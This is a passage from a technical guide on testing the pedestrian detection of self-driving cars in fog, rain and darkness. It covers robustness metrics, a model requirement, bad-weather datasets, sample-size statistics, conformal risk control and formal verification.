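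Faster R-CNN's pass depends on how the conditions are averaged. It scored 7% better in fog than in clear weather, and the Weather Robustness Index counts that gain against the loss at night. Mahin and colleagues also report the drop for each condition separately, with any gain set to zero. Faster R-CNN fails when those drops are averaged, as the second line of the table shows. The index also weights the four conditions equally. If night had half the weight and the other three shared the rest equally, Faster R-CNN would keep only 70%.

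A requirement meant to protect pedestrians has to set a separate limit for pedestrians, because an average over classes can hide a loss for them. In fog, YOLO11m's average rises from 0.682 to 0.688 while its pedestrian score falls by 10.2%, because higher scores for buses and trucks offset the fall. The 23 buses in the foggy images count for as much in the average as the 238 people or the 2,134 cars.

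The floor of 0.40 for pedestrians at night reverses the first result, and a floor on recall reverses it again. Faster R-CNN finds about 23 more of the 829 people in the night images than YOLO11m does, but it also produces about 600 more false alarms. Its precision is 0.31, against 0.74 for YOLO11m. A fair comparison of recall would first set both detectors to the same precision. YOLO11m would probably find more people in that comparison, because it has the higher mAP50, which summarises precision at many levels of recall.

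Neither detector would be fit for use in a self-driving car, since both miss more than 60% of the pedestrians at night. A maker would also train the detector on night images, and a tracker would recover some of the misses. The floors of 0.40 and 0.38 are meant only to distinguish the two detectors.

A confidence threshold chosen in clear weather may also let through a different share of wrong boxes in rain. To check this, Mahin and colleagues group the boxes by confidence score, compare the average score in each group with the share of boxes that are correct, and average the gaps. For Faster R-CNN the average gap grows from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, so its scores become less reliable guides to whether a box is correct. For YOLO11m it stays near 0.02 and is smallest at night. But the calculation covers only the boxes that a detector reports, so missed pedestrians don't affect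 it. YOLO11m also misses the most pedestrians at night, so good calibration can't replace a limit on misses.

### Why the clear-weather baseline needs the same streets

Mahin and colleagues attribute the drops in performance in their study solely to the environment, but their clear and adverse images come from different datasets. BDD100K shows American streets and ACDC mainly Swiss ones, and the two differ in cameras, vehicles and labelling. The change of dataset could make each measured drop larger or smaller than the environment alone would.

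The fog results suggest that differences between the test scenes affect the scores. Fog removes contrast and adds nothing that would help a detector, yet three of the five detectors scored better in fog than in clear weather. One likely reason is that the clear test images contain about 11 cars each and the foggy ones about four, and detectors usually do worse on crowded scenes. The true loss from fog may therefore be larger than the study's figures, and the true loss at night could be larger or smaller than reported.

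This affects a retention rule more than a floor, because a floor doesn't use the clear-weather score. The ranking of the five detectors is also more reliable than the size of their drops, since all five went through the same change of dataset. A maker can largely avoid the problem by driving the same streets with the same car in both conditions. It should also measure the weather during those drives, because the study sorts its images only into categories such as "rain", which don't show whether a result applies at 2 or 20 mm/h.

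### A model requirement

Tamponi and colleagues point out that Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires an appropriate level of robustness but doesn't specify a metric or a threshold. The clauses below combine all three forms for the city car. Their figures are examples, and a maker would have to justify its own.

1. *This requirement applies to one named software version, with its sensors, confidence threshold and tracker settings fixed.* Otherwise a maker could report recall at a low threshold and false alarms at a high one.

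2. *The operational design domain consists of the conditions in the table above, on city streets, at up to 50 km/h. Everything else is outside it.* This is the restrictive mode, so hail and smoke are excluded without further mention.

3. *Testers shall measure rain as a one-minute average within 5 metres of the pedestrian, fog as meteorological optical range, and light in lux at the pedestrian's position.* On a track they should also measure the rain at several points between her and the car, because of the unevenness found at CARISSMA.

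4. *A pedestrian counts as found in time if the tracker accepts her while the car can still stop before reaching her, and keeps her track until the car has stopped or passed.* The second half of the clause covers failures such as the one in Tempe, where the system detected Elaine Herzberg early but repeatedly discarded her earlier positions.

5. *In every combination of conditions in the domain, the car shall find at least 99% of pedestrians in time.* This is the floor. It applies to pedestrians alone, and a good result in fog cannot offset a bad one at night.

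6. *In no combination shall the share of pedestrians found late or not at all exceed twice the share in the reference condition, measured on the same streets with the same car.* This is the retention rule, applied to misses instead of successes. A car that finds 99.9% of pedestrians in time on a clear day and 99% on a wet night would meet clause 5, but its misses would have increased tenfold.

7. *The car shall not brake hard without cause more than once per 1,000 km in any condition in the domain.* Without this limit, a maker could meet clauses 5 and 6 with a detector that reacts to every puddle.

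8. *In rain above 7.6 mm/h or visibility below 200 metres, the car shall drive at no more than 30 km/h, and clauses 4 to 7 apply at that speed.* This brings in the equal-risk rule. The maker has to show that 30 km/h is slow enough, and that the car can recognise these conditions without a rain gauge.

9. *The maker shall also test just inside and just outside each limit of the domain. Outside it, the car shall refuse to start driving itself or shall begin its fallback.* ISO recommends tests outside the ODD to ensure that nobody misuses the system in situations it was not designed for.

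10. *For each combination, the maker shall report the number of different pedestrians in the test and the uncertainty of the result. It shall list every combination that it did not test and give its reasons for expecting the car to pass.* With 180 combinations, this list will be long, and an assessor should read it before the results.

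## Testing the perception software on bad-weather data

Before taking a car to a test track, its maker can run the detector on stored sensor recordings and count the pedestrians it misses. This costs little, and the maker can repeat it for every software version. But the data must cover the conditions in the requirement, have correct labels, and differ from the clear-weather data only in the weather, and no single source of data does all three.

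### Sources of bad-weather data

| Source | Realism | Control over the weather | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded weather | highest | none | drawn by hand, and doubtful where people can't see either | high |
| Computed corruptions | only the effects in the formula | complete | carried over from the clear image | very low |
| Driving simulators | depends on the graphics and sensor models | complete | exact | low once set up |
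| Generative video models | can look convincing, but the physics is unchecked | loose | need checking, because the model may move or erase a person | moderate |
| Fog and rain chambers | real droplets in a short, artificial scene | good, though density can be uneven | exact, because staff place the objects | high |

Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, point out that real fog arrives together with changes in light and traffic, and that a recording crew can note its density but not choose it. Some of the main datasets are:

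| Dataset | Conditions | Size | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy Driving | fog | 101 images | camera |
| DAWN | fog, rain, snow, sand | 1,027 images | camera |
| ACDC | fog, rain, snow, night | 4,006 images, plus clear views of the same places | camera |
| Seeing Through Fog | fog, snow | about 13,000 frames from 10,000 km of driving | cameras, infrared, lidar, radar |
| K-Radar | fog, rain, sleet, snow, clear | 34,994 frames | camera, lidar, radar |
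| FogDrive | simulated fog at three densities | 132,996 frames, each also in clear air | camera, lidar, radar |

The real datasets are small for this purpose. The ACDC images that Mahin and colleagues used show 3,671 people, or about 20 for each of the 180 combinations in the example requirement if they were spread evenly. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey, finds that several widely used driving datasets include night and rain, but fewer include fog, snow, glare or reflections from wet roads.

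*Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) presents a smaller but well-designed dataset, recorded with one car on four routes, each in fog, rain, snow, direct sun, low light and no light. One more recording in good light brings the total to 25 scenarios. Because the routes and cameras stay the same, a tester can attribute more of any difference in results to the conditions. But the six conditions are separate categories, so there is no scenario for a rainy night.

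Labelling bad-weather images is difficult, even when the only question is whether they show rain. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li and colleagues had two people sort 5,933 street images into rainy and dry, with a third to settle disputes, and they could not decide on 1,856. At night, an infrared camera can help because it picks up body heat. *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) describes software that finds people in infrared images and transfers the labels to matching colour images. Detectors trained on these labels did about as well as those trained on manual ones. The *LYNRED Mobility Dataset* (2026) contains 4,000 such image pairs from around Grenoble. A maker should still check automatic labels by hand before using them in a test, because if the infrared software overlooks someone, the test won't count a detector's failure to find that person as a miss.

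Test chambers solve the labelling problem but limit the scenes that can be recorded. The real recordings in *Fog-FWL* (2026), a lidar dataset, contain only artificial fog and nearby vehicles, so they can't be used to test how well a car detects a pedestrian 50 metres away.

### Running a corruption benchmark

A corruption benchmark measures how much a detector loses when software degrades its input in a controlled way. The method became popular with ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers. The driving version nuScenes-C, as *GraphWorld* (2026) describes it, applies 27 corruptions at five severities to a large driving dataset, which gives 135 results besides the clear one. The tester proceeds as follows:

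1. Fix the detector and its settings, and score it on a labelled set of clear images.
2. Apply one corruption to every image at the lowest severity, keeping the labels, since nobody in the scene has moved.
3. Score the detector again by the same rules, and repeat for every severity and corruption.
4. Average over the severities, then over the corruptions, and divide by the clear score.

To add fog to a camera image, simulation software usually applies the Koschmieder model to each pixel, which requires knowing the distance to everything in the image. To add fog to lidar data, it weakens the echo from each object according to the object's distance. Where the fog's own echo would be stronger than the object's, the software replaces the point with a nearer one.

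Panwar and colleagues trained a detector on clear simulated images. It scored an mAP50 of 0.692 on clear images and 0.561, 0.459 and 0.272 in computed fog with visibilities of 165, 100 and 50 metres. The average in fog is 0.431, or 62% of the clear score. If the operational design domain ended at a visibility of 100 metres, the tester would leave out the densest fog, and the average would be 74% of the clear score. The benchmark score therefore depends heavily on the choice of severities. A label such as "severity 3" is of little use in a requirement unless it corresponds to a visibility in metres.

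The labels also include vehicles 100 metres away, where only about 0.25% of a vehicle's contrast remains in the densest fog. Any camera would therefore miss some of them. Reporting results by distance would separate these misses from the ones a better detector could prevent.

Software can imitate dirt and blocked sensors in the same way. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) provides four kinds of camera blockage and three adjustable kinds each for radar and lidar.

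### Checking computed fog against real fog

To check whether simulated fog predicts how much recall a detector loses in real fog, a tester needs recordings of the same street, made by the same car, in clear air and in real fog of known density. The tester adds simulated fog of that density to the clear recording, runs the same detector on all three versions, and compares the losses at each distance. Suppose recall at 50 metres is 0.90 in clear air, 0.70 in simulated fog and 0.55 in real fog. The simulated fog reproduces only 20 of the 35 percentage points lost in real fog, so a maker relying on it would overestimate how well its detector works in fog.

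The tester should repeat this with several detectors. If the detectors rank in the same order in computed fog as in real fog, engineers can use computed fog to choose between designs, even if the size of the performance loss is wrong. To show that a car meets a fixed minimum, they also need the size to be right.

Existing data allow only part of this check. ACDC has images of the same places in real fog and in clear weather, but nobody measured the density of the fog, and the traffic differs between the images. Panwar and colleagues state that results from their simulated fog need validation on real measurements. Half of their scenes are at night, when the Koschmieder model is least reliable.

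Better evidence supports using computed fog for training. In a 2018 experiment that Taylor and colleagues summarise, Sakaridis and colleagues trained a detector further on computed fog, and its average precision for cars in real fog rose from 30.5 to 35.3. However, the real-fog test set had only 33 images. A detector can also learn something useful from computed fog that is too mild or too uniform to predict how much its performance will drop in real fog.

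How realistic an image looks is also a weak guide to how a detector will perform on it. Panwar and colleagues tried several programs that remove fog before detection. A neural network trained on their data restored images much closer to the clear originals than a simple method from 2009 did, but the detector did no better with them. Similarly, computed fog could look right to a person and still affect a detector differently from real fog.

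### Cameras, lidar and radar compared

*RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) compares combinations of sensors on K-Radar's 17,536 test frames. The scores below are average precision, in per cent, for finding sedans on a map seen from above. L4DR and RobuRCDet are existing detectors, and RAF is also the name of the paper's method for adding a camera.

| Detector | Sensors | Normal | Fog | Sleet | Heavy snow |
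|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobuRCDet | camera, radar | 46.9 | 69.2 | 38.5 | 45.1 |
| RobuRCDet with lidar | camera, lidar, radar | 62.2 | 88.6 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
| L4DR | lidar, radar | 76.8 | 89.7 | 59.3 | 53.8 |
| L4DR with a camera, simple version | camera, lidar, radar | 77.0 | 89.4 | 59.9 | 53.2 |
| L4DR with a camera, RAF | camera, lidar, radar | 82.0 | 93.9 | 63.0 | 60.4 |

Every detector in the table scores higher in fog than in normal weather. The fog itself can't be the cause. *RADE-Net* (2026) reports the same pattern for a radar-only detector and attributes it to differences in the number and distance of objects in the recordings. It is therefore safer to compare detectors within one kind of weather than to compare a detector's scores across different kinds, because all five detectors were tested on the same scenes in each kind of weather.

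Adding lidar to RobuRCDet raised its score by about 15 points even in heavy snow. Lidar can perform poorly by itself and still supply detail that radar lacks, so this result need not conflict with *RADE-Net*, where radar alone beat both lidar alone and camera with lidar in almost all kinds of bad weather.

Adding a camera in the simple way hardly changed L4DR's scores, because gains in some recordings offset losses in others. Park and colleagues sorted the recordings by how clear the camera's view was. With a clean view, the camera raised the score from 77.0 to 81.5. With the view completely blocked, it lowered the score from 59.0 to 55.6, and a second detector's score from 38.8 to 25.4. The network had learned to use the camera and still did so when the image showed only snow or water. RAF estimates how reliable each part of the image is and gives unreliable parts less weight. It scored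 80.4 with a clean view and 59.0 with a blocked one, so it kept most of the benefit and avoided the loss.

Panwar and colleagues added radar to a camera and lidar detector, and its score in simulated fog rose by about one point at each density. They left the radar signal undegraded, reasoning that fog barely affects it. However, the version with radar received 13 more rounds of training than the version without, which could explain a gain that small.

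None of these experiments measured pedestrian detection. A person reflects much less radar energy than a sedan, so radar may help less with detecting the woman in the dark coat.

### End-to-end planners and vision-language models

An end-to-end driving model turns sensor data directly into a planned path. It may not output boxes, so the tester has to score the path. *GraphWorld* does this for its own planner on nuScenes-C by checking how often the planned path would hit something in the recording. The planner's average collision rate was 0.08 on clear data and 0.17, 0.16 and 0.17 in computed snow, rain and fog. An older planner, SparseDrive, had rates of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.36 in the same three weather conditions. *GraphWorld*'s planner did better, but its rate still roughly doubled in bad weather. The test is also open-loop, which means the recorded car never follows the plan. If the planner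 would have drifted towards a pedestrian over several seconds, the next frame puts it back on the human driver's path.

A vision-language model accepts images and text and answers in words, and some developers use such models to drive. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested general and driving-specific models with more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about K-Radar scenes. The models saw the camera image along with lidar and radar data drawn as maps. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the right cautious action in 92% of cases, but identified the source of the risk in only 53% and correctly judged whether a path was safe in 54%. Most other models showed a similar pattern. A model that always chose to slow down might do well on the questions about cautious action, so high scores on them are weak evidence that a model understands the scene.

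In the same study, Yan and colleagues also asked how visible objects were to each sensor. They conclude that most models do worse in bad weather, but their figures are mixed. GPT-5 scored 40% in normal weather, 38% in fog and 54% in sleet. Two other models have identical scores in all five kinds of weather, to two decimal places, although their scores for each sensor differ widely, so one model's weather scores are probably a copying error. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, had helped to refine the questions and the visibility labels, which may have given it an advantage even though people checked the questions afterwards.

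Models that take text need tests of their text input as well. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) includes corrupted instructions and distracting in-car conversation alongside corrupted sensor data.

Testing on a real car avoids the open-loop problem. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) ran a driving model with mud on the windscreen, raindrops and glare, after more than 500 tests in software and on the car's hardware. It repeated each condition three times on the full route, which is enough to reveal frequent failures but not rare ones.

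### How far training closes the gap

The simplest remedy is to train on bad-weather data. In the densest fog Panwar and colleagues tested, the detector trained on clear images scored 0.272. Removing the fog from the images first raised the score to 0.438 at best. Training on foggy images raised it to 0.647, recovering 89% of the loss from the clear-air score of 0.692. The same formula generated the training and test fog, so the gain in real fog would probably be smaller.

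Labelled bad-weather images are scarce, so developers can use domain adaptation, which means training on labelled clear images and unlabelled foggy ones while pushing the network to represent both in the same way. Taylor and colleagues list results for images of city streets with computer-generated fog. DA Faster R-CNN (2018) raised mAP from 18.8 to 27.6. DA-Detect (2023) raised it from 23.4 to 42.3, about 85% of the way to the 45.6 reached by a detector that had labels for the foggy images. On a separate set of hazy photographs, a detector that learned to adjust each image before searching it improved from 28.8 to 37.1, compared with 30.8 for ordinary training on the same data.

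How much these remedies reduce performance in clear weather is less clear, because many studies don't report it. Panwar and colleagues trained a separate camera detector for each fog density, but their main results include no clear-weather scores. Their experiment with camera and lidar provides some indirect evidence from light fog. Training only on dense fog instead of light fog raised the score in dense fog from 0.761 to 0.776 but lowered it in light fog from 0.879 to 0.854. Mixing densities did not remove the trade-off. The two mixtures they tried scored 0.893 and 0.908 in light fog, better than either single density, but 0.750 and 0.724 in dense fog, worse than either.

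Yan and colleagues report a model that improved in snow without becoming less accurate in normal weather. After training on normal weather, the model answered 65% of the visibility questions correctly in normal weather and 37% in snow. Further training on bad weather raised these scores to 68% and 63%. But the second stage also used a different training method, so the weather data may not account for all of the improvement.

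The software may also run more slowly. RAF reduced L4DR from 5.4 to 4.2 frames per second on the researchers' computer. If a tracker needs three detections in a row, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 2 metres further before the tracker had them. A maker would use faster hardware, but it should measure the delay as well as the accuracy.

### Differences between pedestrians

A detector can meet a target for average performance and still miss some groups of people much more often than others. Li and colleagues ran eight detectors on four sets of street images, mostly European, with human labels for each pedestrian's age group and sex. They used skin tone labels only for the American set, BDD100K. The table shows average miss rates.

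| Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The difference by age is large and appears in all eight detectors. Even Faster R-CNN, one of the two most accurate, missed 26% of children and 5% of adults across all the images. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to find because they take up fewer pixels. The gap between the miss rates for children and adults grows from 22 percentage points by day to 25 at night, but the ratio between them falls from 2.2 to 1.7 because adults are also much harder to find at night. A requirement that limits the difference between groups therefore has to specify whether it means the gap in percentage points or the ratio.

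The difference between men and women is negligible by day but about 3 percentage points at night, when it is statistically significant. The gap between children and adults hardly changes in rain, but judging by the percentages, the rainy images contain only 20 children.

Findings on skin tone conflict. In Li and colleagues' results, detectors missed people with lighter skin slightly more often at night, but the average difference is not significant. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) cites the same study as finding that detectors miss darker-skinned people more often, perhaps based on an earlier version of it. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites another study that found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. That figure is hard to compare with a miss rate because precision also depends on false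 alarms, which can't be assigned to a skin-tone group.

The samples are also small. Li and colleagues' night images contain about 119 people with darker skin. With miss rates near 45%, a difference for a single detector would have to be about 10 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Their data therefore can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

Pathiraja and colleagues used a simulator because skin tone can't be separated from everything else in the scene in real images. They varied the people, the fog and the darkness independently and tested one detector. Skin tone and body size affected detection, but the effect depended on who else was in the scene. Simulated skin may not reflect light realistically enough for these results to apply to real streets.

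Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that posture also affects detection when they tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors tended to miss people more often if their legs were together, their elbows were straight or they were seen from the side. Pedestrians crossing in front of the car are usually seen from the side, so the side-view bias affects the people most at risk. Hidden legs reduced detection more than a hidden head or upper body.

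Researchers have largely left clothing out of this work, although a person in a dark coat at night shows far more coat than bare skin. They have examined reflective clothing mainly in track tests of real cars.

### Common errors

Test scenes can leak into the training data. Driving datasets consist largely of short videos, and two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. If a tester put 70% of the frames into the training set at random, about 91% of the test frames would have an adjacent frame in the training set. Panwar and colleagues avoided this by assigning whole scenes to either training or testing and keeping the clear and foggy versions of each scene together. DAWN has no official split between training and test images, so two laboratories may report scores for different test images.

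Choosing the final model by its test score is a less obvious leak. In their lidar experiments, Panwar and colleagues saved several versions of each detector during training and reported the one that did best on each test set. This makes every score somewhat too high, and it could explain small differences such as the 1.5-point gain in dense fog.

Another error is to change the city or the camera along with the weather. A maker that can't record the same streets in both clear and bad weather can test the detector on three sets: clear images from the original dataset, clear images from the new one, and bad-weather images from the new one. If recall is 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55, the change of dataset accounts for 10 of the 25 points lost and the weather for the other 15. Labelling ACDC's clear views would make this comparison possible for a detector trained on American streets.

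Combining results from different conditions can hide how much worse the software detects some groups of pedestrians. Across all of Li and colleagues' images, the software's miss rate is 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults, a smaller gap than in either the day or the night images alone. This happens because about 26% of the adults appear in night images, where everyone is harder to detect, but only 12% of the children do, so pooling day and night raises the adults' miss rate more than the children's. A maker should compare groups within each condition and report the number of people beside each rate.

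## How much evidence is enough

The model requirement allows the car to miss at most 1% of pedestrians in any combination of conditions. A test covers only a sample of encounters, so a car that misses nobody in the test may still miss more than 1% on the road. The number of encounters a tester needs depends on the limit, the risk of error the assessor accepts, and how independent the encounters are.

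### Counting encounters

If a car misses a share *p* of pedestrians, the chance that it finds *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. When *n* is large, that value is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A car that finds all of 100 pedestrians could therefore still have a miss rate of 3%. If the car does miss someone, the tester needs more encounters to support the same claim:

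| Misses in the test | Encounters to show fewer than 1 in 100 | Encounters to show fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who plans 299 encounters, sees one miss and then extends the test to 473 gives a bad car a second chance to pass. The longer tests are less likely to fail a good car. A car whose true miss rate is 1 pedestrian in 1,000, a tenth of the 1% limit, would fail the 299-encounter test about a quarter of the time. It would fail the 628-encounter test, which allows two misses, less than 3% of the time.

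The confidence level matters about as much as the limit. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 459 encounters without a miss at 99% confidence, but 69 at 50% confidence. Carmakers sometimes use the 50% level for components.

These numbers apply to one combination of conditions, and the example requirement has 180. Testing them all against the 1% limit would take 53,820 encounters. A maker might instead spread 3,060 encounters evenly over the 180 combinations, see no misses, and report a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. That would be true of the average, but each combination would have had only 17 encounters, which leaves an upper bound of 16% on its miss rate.

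### Why a storm counts as one observation

The calculation assumes that each encounter is drawn independently from the conditions the car will meet. Three hundred frames of one woman crossing the road count as a single encounter, since whatever hides her in one frame usually hides her in the next. Encounters with different pedestrians in the same storm are not fully independent either, because they share the same drop sizes, wet lens and often street. Taylor and colleagues point out that weather persists for minutes, and they keep near-duplicate images together when they divide their data.

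Suppose that in 1 storm out of 20, raindrops blur a detector's lens so badly that it misses a fifth of pedestrians, and that it misses none in the other storms. If the detector encounters the same number of pedestrians in each storm, its miss rate in rain is 1%. A tester who records 3,000 pedestrian encounters across ten storms has a 60% chance of sampling no bad storms. The tester would then report a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, a tenth of the true rate. To have a 95% chance of including at least one bad storm, the tester needs to sample 59 storms, however many pedestrians the detector encounters in each.

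This limits what a large fleet can achieve. Suppose heavy rain falls at night for 0.25% of the hours in a year, and a car driving in it meets two crossing pedestrians an hour. Collecting 3,000 encounters takes 1,500 car-hours of such rain, or 600,000 hours of driving in all weather. A hundred cars driving around the clock in one city would take about eight months, but they would share the same 15 hours of rain. If each spell lasted half an hour, the 3,000 encounters would come from only 30 storms. Adding cars would produce more encounters per storm, but to sample more storms the maker would have to drive in more cities or for more years.

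If the search is for cases where the camera is also dirty, and that happens for one hour in 50, independently of the rain, it would take 34 years instead of eight months. A new software version may also fail where the old one did not, so a strict assessor would restart the count with each release. Makers can replay recorded encounters through the new version, but only as an open-loop test, in which the software's decisions don't change what happens next.

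### The RAND mileage calculation

It is even harder to show by driving that a whole car is safe, because deaths are far rarer than missed pedestrians. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match or beat human drivers. They used the human rates for 2013, including 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The figures below are in miles and assume 95% confidence.

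| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than humans, if none occurs in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than humans | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row comes from the same formula as the count of pedestrians, with miles in place of encounters. With the 11 billion miles in the last row, cars that really are 20% better would have an 80% chance of showing it. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be only 50%. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

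Kalra and Paddock's "Driving to Safety" showed that a maker can't prove by test driving alone, before release, that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The paper's assumptions favour the maker, which strengthens this conclusion. For example, it treats the human rate as exactly known, although the rate changes from year to year and many injuries and crashes go unreported. The conclusion is weaker for injuries and crashes, because a test fleet can drive the few million miles needed to compare those rates.

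The number of years in the calculation assumes a fleet of 100 cars. With 3,000 cars, the same 275 million miles would take five months, but a maker can hardly put that many cars on the road before they are proven safe. Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot programmes that share the liability, along with simulation and scenario tests.

The calculation uses rates for human drivers averaged over all roads and weather, because it concerns cars that can drive wherever a person can. A car that does not drive in heavy rain should be compared with people driving in dry weather, and 275 million miles in sunshine would be weak evidence of safety on wet nights. The formula also assumes that every mile carries the same risk, and it does not separate pedestrians from other victims. At the 2025 rate of 2.03 pedestrian deaths per billion vehicle miles, supporting the first claim for pedestrians alone would take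 about 1.5 billion miles without killing a pedestrian.

Counting missed pedestrians takes far less driving than counting collisions, which is a good reason to write the requirement in terms of misses. The maker then has to explain how misses lead to collisions, since most misses don't.

### Choosing a threshold with conformal risk control

The tests so far judge a detector at a fixed confidence threshold. A method from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) works in the other direction. It starts from the share of objects that the maker is willing to miss, called the budget, and uses labelled images to find a threshold that keeps to it:

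1. Collect *n* labelled calibration images that the detector did not train on.
2. For each possible threshold, work out the share of objects missed in each image, and average over the images.
3. Choose the highest threshold for which *n*/(*n* + 1) × (average share missed) + 1/(*n* + 1) is no more than the budget.

The highest threshold is best because it lets through the fewest false alarms. The formula averages over *n* + 1 images, and the added term accounts for the last one, which nobody has seen yet, by pessimistically assuming that the detector misses everything in it.

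With 99 images and a budget of 20%, the condition is 0.99 × (average share missed) + 0.01 ≤ 0.20, so the average in the calibration images must be at most 19.2%. With nine images the limit drops to 11.1%, and with four the detector would have to find everything in them.

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee than a 95% bound. It keeps the expected share missed in the next image within a set limit, averaged over all the calibration sets the maker might have drawn. An unlucky set can give a threshold at which the system misses more. This is why 99 images with no misses are enough for a limit of 1%, while 99 independent encounters with no misses give a 95% upper bound of 3%.

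The method also assumes that lowering the threshold never increases the number of misses. This holds if a miss means that no box matches the pedestrian. It may fail if the maker also counts a miss when the tracker loses a pedestrian, because extra false boxes can confuse a tracker. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a repair that scores each image by its worst result at the chosen threshold or any lower one. This keeps the guarantee but makes the threshold more cautious. A milder repair applies the same adjustment to the average across images, but its guarantee holds only as the number of images grows without limit.

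### What the guarantee costs at night

Taylor and colleagues applied the method to an unmodified general-purpose detector, YOLOv8x, with a limit of 20% on missed objects. On DAWN, the small set of bad-weather photographs, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog when a single threshold was used for all conditions, and it exceeded the limit there in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4%, but there were 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

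Detection was much harder at night. On BDD100K, a set of American driving images, a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought misses back within the 20% budget, but they produced the 43 to 117 false alarms per image mentioned earlier, which is too many for a car to brake for. Conformal risk control can show that a detector is unfit for night driving, but it can't improve the detector. It also can't meet every budget, because the detector didn't find 11% to 18% of the objects at any usable threshold.

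Medical imaging has a similar problem with false alarms. In a study of lung scans that Taylor and colleagues cite, the method produced about two false alarms per scan for growths that at least three doctors had marked, and 118 per scan on a set where the doctors agreed less. Doubtful labels may also increase false alarms at night if the people drawing boxes around pedestrians can barely see them.

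Taylor and colleagues therefore propose letting the user directly set *λ*, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has a probability *p* of being a real object, keeping it adds 1 − *p* false alarms on average, while discarding it adds *p* misses, equivalent to *λp* false alarms. The box is therefore worth keeping when *p* is at least 1/(1 + *λ*), or 9.1% when *λ* = 10. This only works if the probabilities are accurate, and those learned from BDD100K were too low in DAWN's fog images, where 17% of the boxes near that cut-off were real.

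The work is a preprint on a detector not trained for driving, and parts of it are still planned, including a guarantee on misses for this second rule. The 20% limit on misses also covers all road users together. In an image with nine cars and one pedestrian, missing the pedestrian gives a miss rate of only 10%, so a detector could miss the pedestrian in every such image and stay within the limit. Pedestrians therefore need their own, much lower limit here too.

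The guarantee also assumes that calibration and test images are exchangeable, meaning that only chance decides which image falls in which group. A threshold calibrated on last winter's fog therefore carries no guarantee for thicker fog this winter. Some versions of the bound allow for a difference between the groups, but using them requires knowing its size, which a maker can't measure in advance. Separate thresholds also require the car to identify the weather, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably identify fog.

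### Proving robustness with formal verification

Sampling always leaves some cases untested, but formal verification uses mathematics to cover every case within a stated bound. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the standard for applying it to neural networks, describes three steps. The engineer writes the network as a mathematical model, states the requirement as a formula, and runs a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

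A toy detector with two pixels can produce all three results. One pixel shows a dark coat with a brightness of 40, and the other shows the wall behind it, with a brightness of 120. The detector's score is the difference in brightness divided by 100, which is 0.8 here, and the detection threshold is 0.5.

Suppose noise can change each pixel independently by up to 10 levels. The worst case is a coat at 50 and a wall at 110, which gives a score of 0.6. This proves that the toy detector finds the pedestrian under any such noise, and no one has to test all 441 combinations of whole-number values. If the noise can reach 20 levels, a coat at 60 and a wall at 100 give a score of 0.4, a counterexample in which the detector misses the pedestrian.

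Suppose instead that the light changes, so that both pixels rise or fall together by up to 20 levels. The difference stays at 80 and the score at 0.8, so the detector is robust. But a simple tool that tracks the range of each pixel separately would still treat a coat at 60 beside a wall at 100 as possible, so it would fail to prove that the detector is robust and its result would be inconclusive. In a real network, ranges like these can widen at every layer. More exact tools avoid some of this imprecision but take longer, and ISO/IEC acknowledges that formal methods can be hard to scale.

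Most such proofs are local, meaning that they cover variations of one image. ISO/IEC gives the example of a picture of a car that the network must still recognise after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. The proof doesn't extend to other pictures. A global proof covers all possible inputs, but someone must define which are valid. That is practical for an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose inputs have a clear meaning, but nobody can specify which of all possible pixel patterns are images of a street.

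A limit on pixel changes is a poor way to represent fog. In the earlier example with 100 metres of visibility, fog raised the coat's brightness from 40 to 178 and the wall's from 120 to 189. A limit wide enough to allow a change of 138 levels would also allow the coat and the wall to be equally bright, leaving nothing to detect, so the proof would fail for every detector, however good.

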